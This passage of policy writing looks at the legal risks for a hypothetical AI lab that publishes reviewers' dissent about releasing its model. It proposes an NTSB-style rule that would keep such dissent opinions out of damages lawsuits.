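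Corrin's lawyers would probably worry most about lawsuits. If Heron later harmed someone, the victim's lawyers could quote the dissent to show that Corrin had known of the danger and released the model anyway. Corrin might be tempted to tell its reviewers to put nothing in writing. But engineers' doubts often come out in lawsuits regardless, as they did at Tesla and Google, and a stray email is less likely than the annex to include management's answer. The annex would also make it harder for shareholders to claim that Corrin had concealed the disagreement.

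Congress could reduce the legal risk further. American law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, while letting lawyers use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule for dissent statements would let victims use Heron's test results and logs but not the reviewers' opinions. Some victims would lose their best evidence of what the company knew. Congress could limit that loss by protecting only statements that a lab published before the harm occurred, when customers could still have acted on the warning.
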